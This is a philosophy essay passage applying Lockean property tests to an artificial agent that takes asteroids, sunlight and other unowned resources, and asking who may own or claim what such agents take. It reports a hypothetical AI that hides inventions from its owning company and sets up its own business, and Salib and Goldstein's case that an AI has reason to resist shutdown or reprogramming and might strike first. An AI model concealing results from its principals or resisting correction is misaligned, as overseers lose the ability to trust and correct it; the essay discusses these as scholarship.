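Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that a farmer owns his improvements to the land but not the land itself, and so owes the community a ground-rent. He wanted a national fund to pay everyone 15 pounds at the age of twenty-one and 10 pounds a year from the age of fifty. Henry George, an American journalist and economist, proposed in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that the state should tax away the rent of land and abolish other taxes. Vallentyne, Steiner and Michael Otsuka describe a modern version of this idea, which Kogelmann and Ogden also quote. In it, anyone may take unowned resources without asking, provided they pay the members of society equal shares of the resources' full competitive value, meaning the price that supply and demand would set.

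The agent's owner may keep the value added by turning the raw resource into 1,000 units, because the agent's work created that value. Nobody made the resource itself, so nobody has a better claim than anyone else to what it was worth beforehand. George's followers add that the tax does not discourage work, because a landowner owes the same amount whether he uses the land well or leaves it idle.

Suppose bidding for the resource stops at 400 because that is the most profit a rival with older machines could make from it. The agent then owes 400 in rent, or 4 to each of the hundred people, so its payment of 3 each is 1 too low. (If the company also gets a share, the others each get a few hundredths less.) The agent would keep 600 after paying the full rent, so it still has reason to take the resource.

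But the rent depends on how much the rival can bid. If nobody else had machines, the only other bidders would be the hundred people, who could offer at most the 200 units they get from open use. The rent would then be 2 units each, which Nozick's test already guarantees. For an asteroid that nobody else can reach, the rent would be zero. As under Nozick's test, a more productive agent owes no more than a less productive one. The test is therefore weakest when one taker is far ahead of everyone else.

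A defender could reply that the community should hold the resource back until there is a second bidder, or lease it for short terms and raise the rent as rivals catch up. Either might work for an asteroid, since delay does not diminish it. But both plans need somebody with the authority to refuse the first bid, and the rent test as these writers state it includes no such authority and lets the taker go ahead and pay.

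Varden, writing about Sreenivasan and Otsuka, objects more generally to shares that depend on markets. Trade can turn land with oil under it from almost worthless into very valuable. Prices also change with people's tastes. If Varden comes to prefer Californian pinot noir, everyone's fair share shifts slightly, so each person's rights depend on everyone else's choices rather than on a fixed law. This seems tolerable among millions of buyers, because no one person can move the price much. It seems less tolerable when a single agent does most of the buying, since that agent could reduce what it owes by pretending to want the resource less.

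### Equal chances of a good life

Otsuka thinks equal shares of resources can be unfair. Under the egalitarian proviso in his *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), a person may take unowned resources if and only if he leaves enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. Otsuka leaves open how to measure advantage here, but Spafford reads him as meaning equal opportunity for well-being. Someone who would be worse off under an equal division because of his body or mind, through no fault of his own, has a claim to more.

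Varden describes Otsuka's example of an island with an able-bodied majority and a disabled minority. The able-bodied get the farmland and the disabled get the beaches. The farmers want to use the beaches and will trade food for access, so the disabled can live well without anyone having to work for anyone else or pay a tax to support them.

Since unusual disability gives a person a claim to more, unusual ability should give him a claim to less, so this test is much harder for a productive agent to pass. Here units are a crude measure of welfare, and the company again counts as one claimant with ordinary needs. The agent gets five times as much out of any part of the resource as the hundred people do together. The company would therefore have as much as each of them if it took only about one five-hundredth of the resource, and everyone would have just under 2 units. If the company may pay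 people instead of leaving resources for them, it has to divide the 1,000 units equally, which gives everyone about 9.9 units, 6.9 more than a payment of 3.

The company might fairly object that it spent years building the agent, since the argument for Otsuka's test is about unchosen advantages and hard work is not one. Someone would then have to work out how much of the agent's lead is due to effort and how much to luck. Kogelmann and Ogden doubt that anyone could make such fine judgments about welfare in practice, and suggest shares of resources as a rough substitute. This may be good enough for human farmers, but for the agent it would raise the company's limit from 1/500 to 1/101, and so ignore most of the difference in ability that the test was meant to correct.

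### A living that does not depend on the taker

A. John Simmons reads the proviso as protecting independence. In *The Lockean Theory of Rights* (1992), which Varden quotes, he holds that everyone has a right to a fair share of the world's resources, though not to any particular piece. The proviso therefore rules out any "appropriation that denies others an opportunity equal to one's own". The size of the share depends on how many people there are at the time. Once land is scarce, owners need not give any to latecomers, but must leave them some other way to make a living in "a condition of nondependence". If no such living is available, latecomers may take some of what the owners have.

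Simmons argues that people need property to stay alive and to govern their own lives, and that nobody can plan a life around holdings that others may redistribute every time a child is born. He therefore rejects constant redistribution as well as unlimited accumulation. On this view, income alone doesn't settle whether a taking is acceptable. The hundred people used to support themselves from the resource. If none of them can now live without dealing with the agent, they have lost their independence, which neither 3 units nor 30 would restore.

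Varden objects that Simmons's own latecomers are not independent. If they must take a job to make a living, they depend on whoever hires them. They also need somewhere to live, but the owners have exclusive rights to the land and may keep them off it. No single owner can ensure that the economy as a whole offers enough opportunities, so it is unclear what each owner has to do.

Spafford sets out a view of Bas van der Vossen's that answers the point about jobs. Van der Vossen cares whether a person's ability to exercise her rights, including her right to acquire property, depends on somebody else's choice. A latecomer turned away by one employer doesn't depend on any employer if a thousand others would take her, but she depends completely on a single owner who holds everything.

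Spafford argues that van der Vossen's condition rules out taking everything, even when there are many employers. Suppose X takes some land, Y takes the rest, and Z arrives late. If only Y will hire Z, she depends on Y, so Y's taking violates the condition. If both will hire her, she depends on neither, but Y was allowed to take his land only because X is willing to hire Z. Y's right to take land then depends on X's will, so X's taking violates the condition. Adding W, who took land before X and is also willing to hire Z, makes X's taking permissible, but X's right then depends on W's will in the same way. Spafford concludes that some land has to stay open however many owners there are, and that latecomers must be able to take an equal share of it, because otherwise some people would have a larger right to acquire things than others for no good reason.

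This argument treats a very slight dependence as subjection. In a market with ten thousand willing employers, it seems odd to say that the first of them has the next in his power. But the agent fails van der Vossen's test even without this argument, because once the agent has taken the whole resource, anyone with no other way to make a living depends on that one owner.

An unconditional income might protect people better than a job does. In *The Problem of Property*, Widerquist understands freedom as the effective power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other people. He objects that very unequal ownership forces people without property to serve those who have it, and he wants everyone to have an income that covers at least their basic needs, whether they work or not. If the agent had to pay such an income, people would not have to do anything for the agent in return, but they would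 still need the payments to continue.

### Enough for a life of projects

Fabian Wendt proposes a sufficiency test in *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He holds that private property is justified only as a practice that leaves everyone with enough resources to live as a "project pursuer", someone who can make plans and carry them out. The condition applies to the practice as a whole, not to particular takings. It does not require that everyone reach this threshold if that would undermine the point of having property. People may get what they need by trade or as a gift, so nobody has to leave unowned things for them to take. Wendt leaves open which institutions should meet the condition. He suggests a basic income as one possibility, and thinks one could argue that a society without a state would meet it too.

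Wendt (2022), in *The Project Pursuit Argument for Self-Ownership and Private Property*, argues that people have a reason to have private property because almost every project needs things outside a person's own body, and people have to be able to count on keeping them. Anyone who accepts property for this reason should also care that everybody has enough of it to pursue projects. Wendt therefore treats property as a convention that has to meet this threshold.

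If the threshold for the hundred people is 5 units each, the agent's payment of 3 leaves each of them 2 short. Open use never gave them more than 2 units each, so nobody could have brought them all up to 5 then. With 1,000 units, the agent can bring them all up to 5 and keep half. The sufficiency test can therefore require a taker to leave people much better off than they were before, which Nozick's test never does.

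*Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* contends that Wendt's argument for the proviso implicitly assumes equal concern for persons, and that this assumption supports equal shares unless there is some further reason for unequal ones. *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* argues that his case for the proviso fails as it stands. After Wendt answered this criticism, Lamont Rodgers replied that the argument either begs the question or is unsurprising.

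Wendt could answer the egalitarians that we have much stronger reason to give resources to someone who can't pursue any projects than to someone who already can. This seems right, although people with more resources can still pursue projects that others can't. A more practical problem is that the test doesn't set a limit for any particular taker. If the agent took one more asteroid after the practice had stopped leaving people enough, it would be unclear whether that taking was the wrongful one. Somebody first has to turn the threshold into taxes or duties for particular owners.

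### Powers with nothing to work on

Suppose a man buys all the land around a farmer's house and refuses to let her cross it. He hasn't touched her or her property, but she can no longer use her ability to walk, farm or trade. Mack (2009), in *The Self-Ownership Proviso*, starts from the claims people have over their own bodies, talents and energies. His proviso forbids owners to severely disable other people's "world-interactive powers", their capacities to act on things around them. Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, explains that Mack applies it to first takings, later uses and whole systems of property. According to Spafford, Mack insists that the proviso limits what owners may do with their property but doesn't reduce their ownership of it.

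The argument is that owning one's powers must include some protection against others making them useless. Russell supports this by asking where the self ends. If it ends at the skin, someone locked out of the whole outside world still owns himself completely. Russell contrasts this with a libertarian view on which self-ownership is inseparable from a right to control things outside the body.

Critics doubt that self-ownership can justify this constraint. *The self-ownership proviso* (2018), a critique that shares its main title with Mack's essay, argues that it cannot. *On Mack on Locke on Property* holds that people could fully own themselves even if natural resources stayed in common forever and nobody had the power to appropriate them. On this view, that power comes from an independent right to property. These objections may well be right about where the constraint comes from, but an independent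 right to property could be subject to the same limit.

Rodgers finds the proviso plausible, but thinks Mack must rely on the natural, unowned world as a baseline more than he wants to. It is indeed hard to say that an owner has disabled someone's powers without some idea of what that person could have done if the place had stayed unowned.

Whether the agent passes depends on what else the hundred people can do. If they can farm or trade elsewhere, the agent has probably not disabled them, and it passes. If the resource was the only thing they could work on and the agent has no use for their labour, it fails, even though it feeds them better than they fed themselves.

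### The power to stop paying

Locke contrasts freedom with being subject to the "inconstant, uncertain, unknown, Arbitrary Will of another Man". The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit developed a similar idea in *Republicanism* (1997). He understands freedom as the absence of domination, which is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still not free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit's book is about government, but his idea suggests a test for taking unowned things, that nobody may take them in a way that gives him this kind of power over others.

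Suppose the agent raises its payment from 3 units to 6 and has never missed a payment. If it can stop paying whenever its goals change, and people have nothing to fall back on, they have good reason not to annoy it. It therefore still dominates them after the increase.

One objection is that the test sets no numerical limit and might rule out almost every owner, since even a baker can refuse to sell someone bread. But unlike the baker's customers, the hundred people have no other owner to go to. A court that could make the agent pay would also end the domination without taking back any part of the resource. This works only if the court can enforce its rulings against the agent, which may be harder the more the agent owns.

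### Verdicts on a payment of 3

With a rent of 400 and a sufficiency line of 5, the tests give the following results for an agent that takes the whole resource and pays each person 3 units.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's test | Leave each person with at least 2 | Passes |
| Equal shares of the resource | Take no more than 1/101 | Fails |
| Rent | Pay each person 4 | Fails by 1 |
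| Equal opportunity for welfare | Take about 1/500, or bring each person to about 9.9 | Fails by 6.9 |
| Fair share with independence | Leave people a living that does not depend on it | Fails if nobody can live without dealing with it |
| Sufficiency | See that each person has 5 | Fails by 2 |
| Ban on disabling others' powers | Leave people something to use their abilities on | Passes only if they can work elsewhere |
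| Non-domination | Have no power to cut people off at will | Fails if it can stop paying |

A payment of 5 would satisfy the rent and sufficiency tests and leave the agent with 500 units. A larger payment alone would not satisfy the independence and non-domination tests.

### A model in which one household takes everything

Kogelmann and Ogden ask whether a strict limit on taking would help the people it is meant to protect. In their article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, they model two households, A and B, that start with unowned land and live for several periods. Each household decides whether to invest in land, how much to work, and what to buy and sell. The households can produce a simple good, such as apples, or one that benefits from improvements to the land, such as advanced crops. Both goods need land and labour in fixed proportions, but after t periods of investment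 the land yields γ^t times as much of the second good, where γ is greater than 1.

A household claims unowned land by investing in it. In the first period, investing costs household A nothing but costs household B so much that B never does it. A keeps this advantage in the next period with probability p, and otherwise it passes to B. Households can hire each other, and at the end of each period they trade goods and land at market prices.

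The model covers two versions of the proviso. The right-libertarian version lets a household claim any unowned land, so A takes all of it at once. The left-libertarian version limits each household to half, so A takes half and the rest stays unclaimed until B can invest. Total investment, total production and A's welfare are all higher without the limit.

Over two periods, B does better without the limit if and only if γ or p is high enough. If B stays disadvantaged, it could not claim the half that the limit keeps open, and it may be able to buy improved land from A. If the advantage passes to B, it can claim free, unimproved land under the limit, but without the limit it has to buy land that A has improved. Buying is better for B only when improvement makes a large enough difference.

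Over a long enough time, both households do better without the limit, whatever the values of γ and p. This remains true in the model if A may take more than half and pay B for the excess, because any such charge stops A from investing in all the land in the first period. It also holds if wealth makes a household more likely to keep its advantage, as long as a household that owns everything might still lose that advantage. Kogelmann and Ogden conclude that people who mainly want to help the worst-off should prefer the lax version if they take a long view. They set aside the argument that inequality lets some people dominate others, and say they are unsure what, if anything, their model implies about it.

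The model is a useful warning against leaving good land idle for the sake of equality, but several of its assumptions are doubtful when one player is far more productive than everyone else. In the model, A's land needs labour, so B can earn wages without owning anything, but an agent that builds its own diggers may not need to hire anyone. Kogelmann and Ogden also assume that nobody has monopoly power. They say that some monopoly power would help the left-libertarian version but wouldn't overturn the long-run result unless it prevented all profitable trade. An agent that holds every asteroid and has no reason to sell might prevent such trade.

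B's ability to buy land matters more than Kogelmann and Ogden's summary on the journal's website suggests. They write there that investment benefits everyone by lowering the price of goods relative to wages. In the article, however, wages fall in proportion to prices, so cheaper goods leave a household that owns no land no better off. B gains by buying improved land. If A will never sell and never loses its advantage, B is exactly as well off under either version.

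The model also treats unclaimed land as idle, whereas the hundred people were getting 200 units from theirs before the agent took it. The long-run benefit to "both households" goes to their descendants, and the people who go short in the early periods may be dead by the time the investment pays off.

Finally, the left-libertarian version in the model doesn't give B a title to half the land at the start. If it did, B could rent its half to A immediately. Kogelmann and Ogden note that if households began with property and could trade without cost, they would bargain their way to an efficient outcome however the property was divided. Their result counts against keeping land empty until B can use it, but not against giving B a share it can rent out. Not every charge discourages investment, either. In the hundred-person example, an agent that takes the whole resource can pay 400 in rent and still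 gain 600.

### Which tests limit the size of a holding

Steiner's literal rule and Otsuka's proviso require a taker to leave part of the resource untouched, so they cap what it may take. Steiner's cap is easier to apply, since it depends only on the number of claimants and the size of the stock. But it limits only what someone first takes, not what they later acquire. In Varden's example, B ended up with 23 of the 30 units by selling wine. Similarly, an agent that began with 1/101 of a resource could buy the rest from people who preferred the income.

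The rent test requires a payment and the sufficiency test requires a guaranteed minimum, but neither limits how much an agent may own. An agent that can pay the rent and provide the minimum may own everything, though rent does make each further claim cost something when other people want the same resource.

Simmons's test, Mack's test and a test based on Pettit's idea all limit the power that a taker may have over others. They limit the size of a holding only where a larger holding would bring more of that power. An agent that took forty of a country's fifty lakes might pass all three tests if people could live well from the other ten. An agent that took the only lake in a country with no other water could fail all three, however small the lake.

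## Who can own, and who must be left enough

When the agent takes the whole resource and pays each of the hundred people 3 units, somebody keeps the other 700, and that need not be the agent. The example also counts only those hundred people, although people born later, and perhaps some machines, may have claims too. Who owns the takings and who has a claim on them can matter as much as the choice between Nozick's test and a stricter one.

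### The servant's turf

In section 28 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke names three things that a man may take from a common and own without anybody's consent: the grass his horse has bitten, the turf his servant has cut and the ore he has dug himself. An artificial agent resembles the horse in that a company can own it, and the servant in that it can follow complicated instructions. Locke's servant was a free man who sold his service for wages, so he must have owned his labour before he sold it, whereas software that belongs to a company has no labour of its own to sell. This difference doesn't change who owns what is taken from the common, which is the master in both cases.

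On this model, what an agent takes belongs to its principal, and the proviso limits the principal's total. A company with ten thousand digging machines therefore has one allowance, which under the equal-share test would be 1/101 of the resource in the example.

The servant passage is hard to reconcile with Locke's assurance that one man's labour could never appropriate much. A master with fifty servants can cut fifty times as much turf as one man working alone. Locke could perhaps ignore this because servants are scarce and have to eat, and because a servant who dislikes his wages can cut turf for himself as long as some of the common remains. These limits do not apply to a company whose machines build more machines.

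It may also be unclear who the master is when one firm develops an agent that runs on a second firm's computers and takes instructions from a customer. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, suggests that people who tailor an AI tool to their own values and goals mix their labour with it, which supports treating the personalised tool as their property. But the developer could make the same argument, having put much more labour into building it. The proviso seems best applied to whoever ends up controlling the ore. If a million customers each direct an agent and keep what it digs, there are a million takers, but if the developer keeps the ore and pays the customers a fee, the developer is the only taker.

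### An agent that nobody owns

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that when one AI system creates another without instructions from a human, nobody owns the new one. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, disagrees. He imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that builds an AI to look for gaps between existing patents and tells it to generate profit. The AI finds valuable inventions, doesn't report them, and sets up a business, Orphan, Inc., which uses them to sell medical software. Current American law would largely prevent this, because it requires natural persons at the top of a chain of ownership. Fagan supposes that the law has changed and asks who owns Orphan.

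Fagan assigns ownership to Parent by accession, the legal doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of something prominently connected with it. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and soil that a river gradually deposits belongs to the owner of the bank. Fagan grants that an AI fits these cases poorly, since it can run for ever, far from its maker, and do quite different work. Hume even listed separate and independent existence among the things that make one part of a compound object more considerable than another, which would favour Orphan. Fagan settles the matter on economic grounds, arguing that Parent will invest less in building such systems if it can't keep what they produce, and most if it keeps everything.

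This is a good argument about software that Parent paid to develop, but it is weaker for an asteroid, which would be there whether or not anybody invested. Accession also settles only the dispute between Parent and its own machine. The hundred people have no part in that dispute, and they can claim from Parent whatever they could claim from Orphan.

Fagan treats an agent differently if nobody can trace it to an owner. Its maker may have lost it, another AI may have created it without a record, or somebody may have built it to run anonymously. If the agent sits on a firm's private server, Fagan would give it to the firm. If it sits on a large cloud service, the host has no more control over it than anyone else, so he would apply the rule of first possession, under which the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody becomes the owner. Governments or charities could pay a bounty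 for capturing an agent when the capture costs more than the agent is worth.

An agent without a principal is therefore an unowned thing, like a wild animal. Suppose it has been mining for five years and has machines on a thousand asteroids. Fagan doesn't discuss this case, but if accession applied, whoever broke the encryption would own the asteroids as well as the software. That seems wrong, because a wild horse doesn't acquire the grass it bites, for itself or for the person who later catches it. It is better to treat the asteroids as still unowned, so that the captor gets the agent but has to meet the proviso before claiming any of the asteroids.

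Otherwise a company could release an agent, deny any connection to it and capture it later with a key the company had kept. Fagan worries about a similar trick with taxes, in which a creator disowns an AI that secretly sends the creator its profits. He doesn't think giving the AI legal personality would solve this, because the AI could then create untraceable agents of its own.

### Letting an agent keep what it earns

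Other writers would let AI systems own property, mainly to keep people safe. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law pushes humans and very capable AI systems towards conflict. The law treats such a system as its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by only 40%, the developer would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once the developer switches it off or reprograms it. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first.

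This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace than at war. Suppose, for illustration, that peace gives each side 5, a surprise attack gives the attacker 7 and the victim 0, and open war gives each side 2. Attacking gets a side 7 instead of 5 if the other is peaceful, and 2 instead of 0 if the other attacks, so both attack and end up with 2.

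Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue. But the two sides could make many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. If each year of trade is worth 1 more to each side, peace is worth 8 after three years, which is more than the 7 a side would get by attacking. A right not to be switched off would not have this effect, because it creates no new wealth to share and people couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, so peace isn't guaranteed, and Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are not a complete solution.

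They assume that people will have something to sell. They argue that this may last longer than many expect, because an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them for the tasks on which its own time would be least well spent. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* doesn't rely on this assumption. He asks why the other forty-nine American states don't seize Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. His main explanation is that everyone else would then fear being next, and would stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if people did no work and lived entirely on rents. Assadi adds that if AI systems could demand wages, developers would recover their costs only from systems that wanted to repay them, so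 developers would have a commercial reason to make their systems well disposed.

In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan objected that AI systems could choose to take property only from those who produce nothing. That group would include people, while a system that still did useful work would have little to fear. Assadi replied that every system will eventually become obsolete, and will not want there to be a rule by then that the useless lose their property. Filan noted that this depends on AI progress continuing after people have dropped out of the economy, and on new systems replacing old ones. If AI systems or their owners could keep upgrading the systems, the fear of obsolescence would be weaker. Assadi asked why people could not have upgrades too, but Filan thought a machine would probably be easier to improve than a brain.

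Assadi also accepts that his argument fails if a single system overtakes everyone else, because nobody would be left to draw lessons from the theft. He thinks a sudden leap of this kind has a 5–10% chance of happening. He accepts that the argument fails, too, if AI systems can coordinate so well that they don't need property rights. The worst precedent he finds is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where settlers took everything from people with much simpler technology and, by his account, no authorities to negotiate with.

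Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that an AI system should be able to keep what it gets from willing partners, not that it should be able to appropriate unowned resources. A law could let an agent hold the computing power it earned from a contract without letting it claim an asteroid. Salib and Goldstein's argument gives a reason to separate these rights, since an agent that can get its metal and energy from unowned sources has less need to trade. Assadi's argument doesn't cover unowned resources either, because taking an asteroid that belongs to nobody doesn't frighten other owners the way seizing Alaska does. An agent with every reason to respect human property could therefore still take everything that people don't yet own.

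### Using things up without owning them

Ruling that machines can't own anything isn't enough either. According to *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026), a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood. Such a law would prevent an agent from holding title to an asteroid, but the agent could still melt the asteroid down or cover the only good landing site with machines.

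If the proviso covers only acquiring property, a company can avoid it by having an agent use up an asteroid without claiming to own it. Miners who arrive ten years later would have nothing left to mine and no owner to hold to the proviso. So the proviso has to apply to any act that leaves other people with less to use, whether the agent consumes the resource or only keeps them away from it.

Steven Luper (1999), in *Natural Resources, Gadgets and Artificial Life*, holds that it would be unjust to launch a device towards the sun that would block the light to a large part of the earth a hundred years from now, even if the launch injured nobody. Whoever launched it could deprive others of sunlight without claiming to own it.

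Extending the proviso to use makes it much broader, since everybody uses air and daylight all the time. Most of this use is harmless because it leaves as much for everyone else, like the man drinking from the river in Locke's example. Title still matters for things the agent isn't using. Without it, an asteroid becomes open to all again when the machines leave, and the agent can't sell it or charge others for access in the meantime.

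Nozick's test needs little change because it is already based on what people lose when they are no longer free to use a thing. The rent test needs more change because an agent that never buys an asteroid makes no purchase on which to charge rent. Somebody would have to charge for the ore as it is extracted or for the time the machines stay.

### People who come later

Some of the people who would have used the ore may not exist yet. Luper imagines that only twelve people are alive, and that each can use at most a twelfth of the world's resources. By Locke's rule each may take a twelfth, which leaves nothing unowned. They then have twenty-four children and leave everything to six of them. The other eighteen own no resources and can use land only on terms the six set, though they had no less claim to it than the original twelve.

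A defender of property will answer, as Schmidtz does about latecomers, that the eighteen are probably richer than they would have been in a world without owners. If true, that would satisfy Nozick's test. Luper doubts that it is true, but also thinks it is irrelevant, because he wants everyone to have the greatest liberty that all can have equally, however well off they are. Adapting an idea from the American philosopher John Rawls, he asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. He thinks they would choose fair access for every generation rather than let the living buy up the sunlight cheaply and leave it to their own children.

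This rule suits sunlight, because using it today leaves as much for tomorrow. It is harder to apply to an ore body, which mining depletes. If a hundred people share 1,000 tonnes of platinum, each gets 10 tonnes. If forty-nine later generations of the same size have equal claims, each person gets 200 kilograms. Nobody knows how many generations there will be, so the first cannot work out how much it may take. Putting the rent into a permanent fund and paying out only the interest would be fairer than leaving metal in the ground for people who may never exist.

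Nozick's test has a different difficulty with future people. A large taking changes where people live and work, whom they meet, and so which children are born. Someone born a century later might not have existed without the taking, so it can hardly have made them worse off. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, called this the non-identity problem. The test could avoid the problem by comparing the people alive in a given year with those who would have been alive without the taking, but it would no longer serve its purpose of protecting particular people from loss.

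### Machines as claimants

Locke wrote that God gave the earth to mankind in common, so on a literal reading, machines are not among those who hold it in common. A secular version of the proviso needs another reason to exclude them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar approach the moral standing of AI systems through Rawls, whereas most writers on the subject ask whether the systems can feel anything. For Rawls, someone counts as a full and equal member of society if he has two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice, meaning that he can understand fair terms and act on them, and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires feeling, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person with claims of its own. They think developers may soon be able to build these powers into AI systems, though they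 don't think present systems have them or that future ones will acquire them by accident.

They imagine an AI system that has both powers but no feelings, and an upgrade that gives it the faint sentience of a shrimp and changes nothing else. If personhood required feeling, the upgrade would raise the system from the standing of a chair to that of a citizen, which seems far too large a jump for so small a change. They also object that it would be unfair to demand proof of feeling from machines alone, since nobody can prove their own feelings to a determined sceptic.

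The shrimp case is effective against someone who thinks that even the slightest feeling is enough to complete a person. It is less effective against the view that resources matter because of what they do for someone's life. On that view, it is hard to see what an asteroid could do for a being to which nothing feels good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would reply that such a being could still have projects, and could have helped produce the goods that others now propose to keep from it. That reply is more convincing for wages than for unowned metal, which nobody produced.

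They don't think an artificial person would have the same claims as a human one. Rawls assumed that people are roughly equal in power and need one another because resources are moderately scarce. A machine that runs on electricity, can't die of old age and can be in several places at once may not fit either assumption. It might also copy itself, merge with its copies or restore an earlier version, and then it would be unclear how many persons it is.

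Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe several ways machine minds could come to have stronger claims than people. A machine might think thousands of times faster, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. It might also feel more intense pleasure, or live on much less. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, because machine minds can be copied quickly, they could soon vastly outnumber people and make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". They warn that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity.

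A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that that paper conflates two ways for machines to outweigh people. One mind may have a stronger claim than one human, or a great many minds may have a stronger claim together. The distinction matters for the proviso because large numbers of minds are a problem for both equal shares and Otsuka's test, which gives everyone an equal chance of a good life. A single mind that gets enormous pleasure from each unit of resources would be a serious problem for a rule that maximised total happiness, but under equal shares it gets one share like anyone else, and under Otsuka's test it may get less because it needs less.

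### Nine hundred copies

Suppose the agent makes 900 copies of itself, and each copy counts as a claimant alongside the hundred people. (To keep the numbers round, assume the company and the original agent claim nothing.) A rent of 400 units is now split among 1,000 claimants instead of 100, so each gets 0.4 units instead of 4. Each person had 2 units when the resource was open to all, so each has lost four-fifths of that. The taking fails Nozick's test, which would have guaranteed each person 2 units, but passes the equal-share test, even though that test looked much stricter.

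A higher rent would not solve this. If the copies were free to bid against one another, and each could make 1,000 units from the resource, they might push the rent up to 1,000, but that would still be only 1 unit each. Dividing the resource itself would be worse for anyone who went on working as before, because a thousandth of it would yield 0.2 units. With the rent at 400, people fall below what they had once there are more than a hundred copies.

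Nozick's test also has a weakness. The 2 units are what each person gets when only a hundred people use the resource. If the copies would have existed anyway and been free to use it, they might have crowded the people out, and the baseline would be much lower. The guarantee of 2 units is safe only if the baseline excludes copies that the taking made possible. One reason to exclude them is that a copy that exists only because the agent took the resource can't claim that the taking made it worse off.

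The company also has a motive to make copies, because it would get back 360 of the 400 units it paid in rent if it could collect their shares. The servant model rules this out, because a machine that belongs to the company is like Locke's horse, which was not one of the commoners. Only free copies would count as claimants, but if they shared the company's aims, they could still give it their 360 units.

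There are at least three ways to repair the rule. The amounts below assume a rent of 400.

| Rule | Each person gets | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy has a full claim | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All the copies share one claim | 3.96 | 0.0044 |
| Only those who existed before the copying have claims | 4 | 0 |
| Each person gets 2 first, then everyone shares the rest | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Sharing one claim is reasonable if the copies are one person running in 900 places. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. But copies that spend years apart develop different memories and do different work, as identical twins do, and nobody would make twins split one share. If the copies are separate persons, sharing one claim leaves each with about a nine-hundredth of what a human gets. If copies instead gain full claims once they differ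 enough, the agent can get more claims by making each copy slightly different from the start.

A fixed date is simpler, but it treats the copies as Luper's twelve parents treated the eighteen children. It would also exclude human babies, unless somebody could say why a baby has a claim and a copy doesn't. The most plausible reason is speed, since a human population can't grow tenfold in a week. Luper's principle addresses speed directly by letting a generation use resources and reproduce at given rates only if each later generation could reasonably be expected to do the same. He was writing about human families, but an agent that doubled its numbers every month would break the rule. The rule restricts making copies, rather than the claims of existing copies. A related rule would require whoever creates a copy to provide for it out of their own share. Either rule might work if somebody could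 enforce it in advance. If nobody did, the copies would exist through no fault of their own and would still need something to live on.

Guaranteeing 2 units to each human leaves them as well off as they were, but if the copies are persons, it gives one kind of person eleven times as much as another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that ranking persons by how much they feel would amount to a caste system, and ranking them by species seems open to the same objection. A minimum based on what each claimant needs would be easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so a human needs 120 times as much energy as a copy.

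If the sufficiency line for a person is 5 units, as before, the line for a copy would then be about 0.04. The hundred people would need 500 units and the 900 copies about 38, leaving the agent 462 of its 1,000. People would get more because they need more to stay alive, so the difference would not imply that the copies mattered less. The 1,000 units would run out at 12,000 copies. Four more doublings would take the number of copies past that, so even this repair needs a limit on copying.

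## Sunlight, orbits and asteroids

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 of them, or one part in 2.2 billion. Nobody owns the rest, and almost nobody uses it. An artificial agent with enough solar collectors could take all but a billionth of the Sun's output and still leave twice what the Earth now receives, so sunlight seems even more plentiful than the water in Locke's river. But any of the water left in the river would serve other drinkers equally well, while the remaining sunlight would help people on Earth only if it reached the Earth.

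### Dividing the Sun's output

People now use the light that falls on the Earth and a tiny amount that falls on satellites. An agent that leaves this light alone makes nobody worse off, so under Nozick's test it may take more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's output without compensating anyone. It might owe compensation later, once people could have built collectors of their own.

The equal-share test allows the agent's owner one of 8.2 billion equal shares of the Sun's output, or about 4.7 × 10^16 watts. That is over a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and more than two thousand times the roughly 2 × 10^13 watts that humanity gets from its fuels and power stations. A company could therefore obey the test and still have far more energy than the whole present economy uses. Everyone else would be entitled to just as much, but most people would have no way to collect it.

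Under the sufficiency test, how much the agent must leave depends on how much counts as enough. If everyone needs 10 kilowatts, roughly what an average American uses across all forms of energy, the agent must leave 8.2 × 10^13 watts.

| Test | What the agent has to leave | As a part of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's test | The light people already use, about 1.7 × 10^17 watts | One part in 2.2 billion |
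| Equal-share test | Everything except 4.7 × 10^16 watts | All but one part in 8.2 billion |
| Sufficiency test at 10 kilowatts each | 8.2 × 10^13 watts | Two parts in ten trillion |

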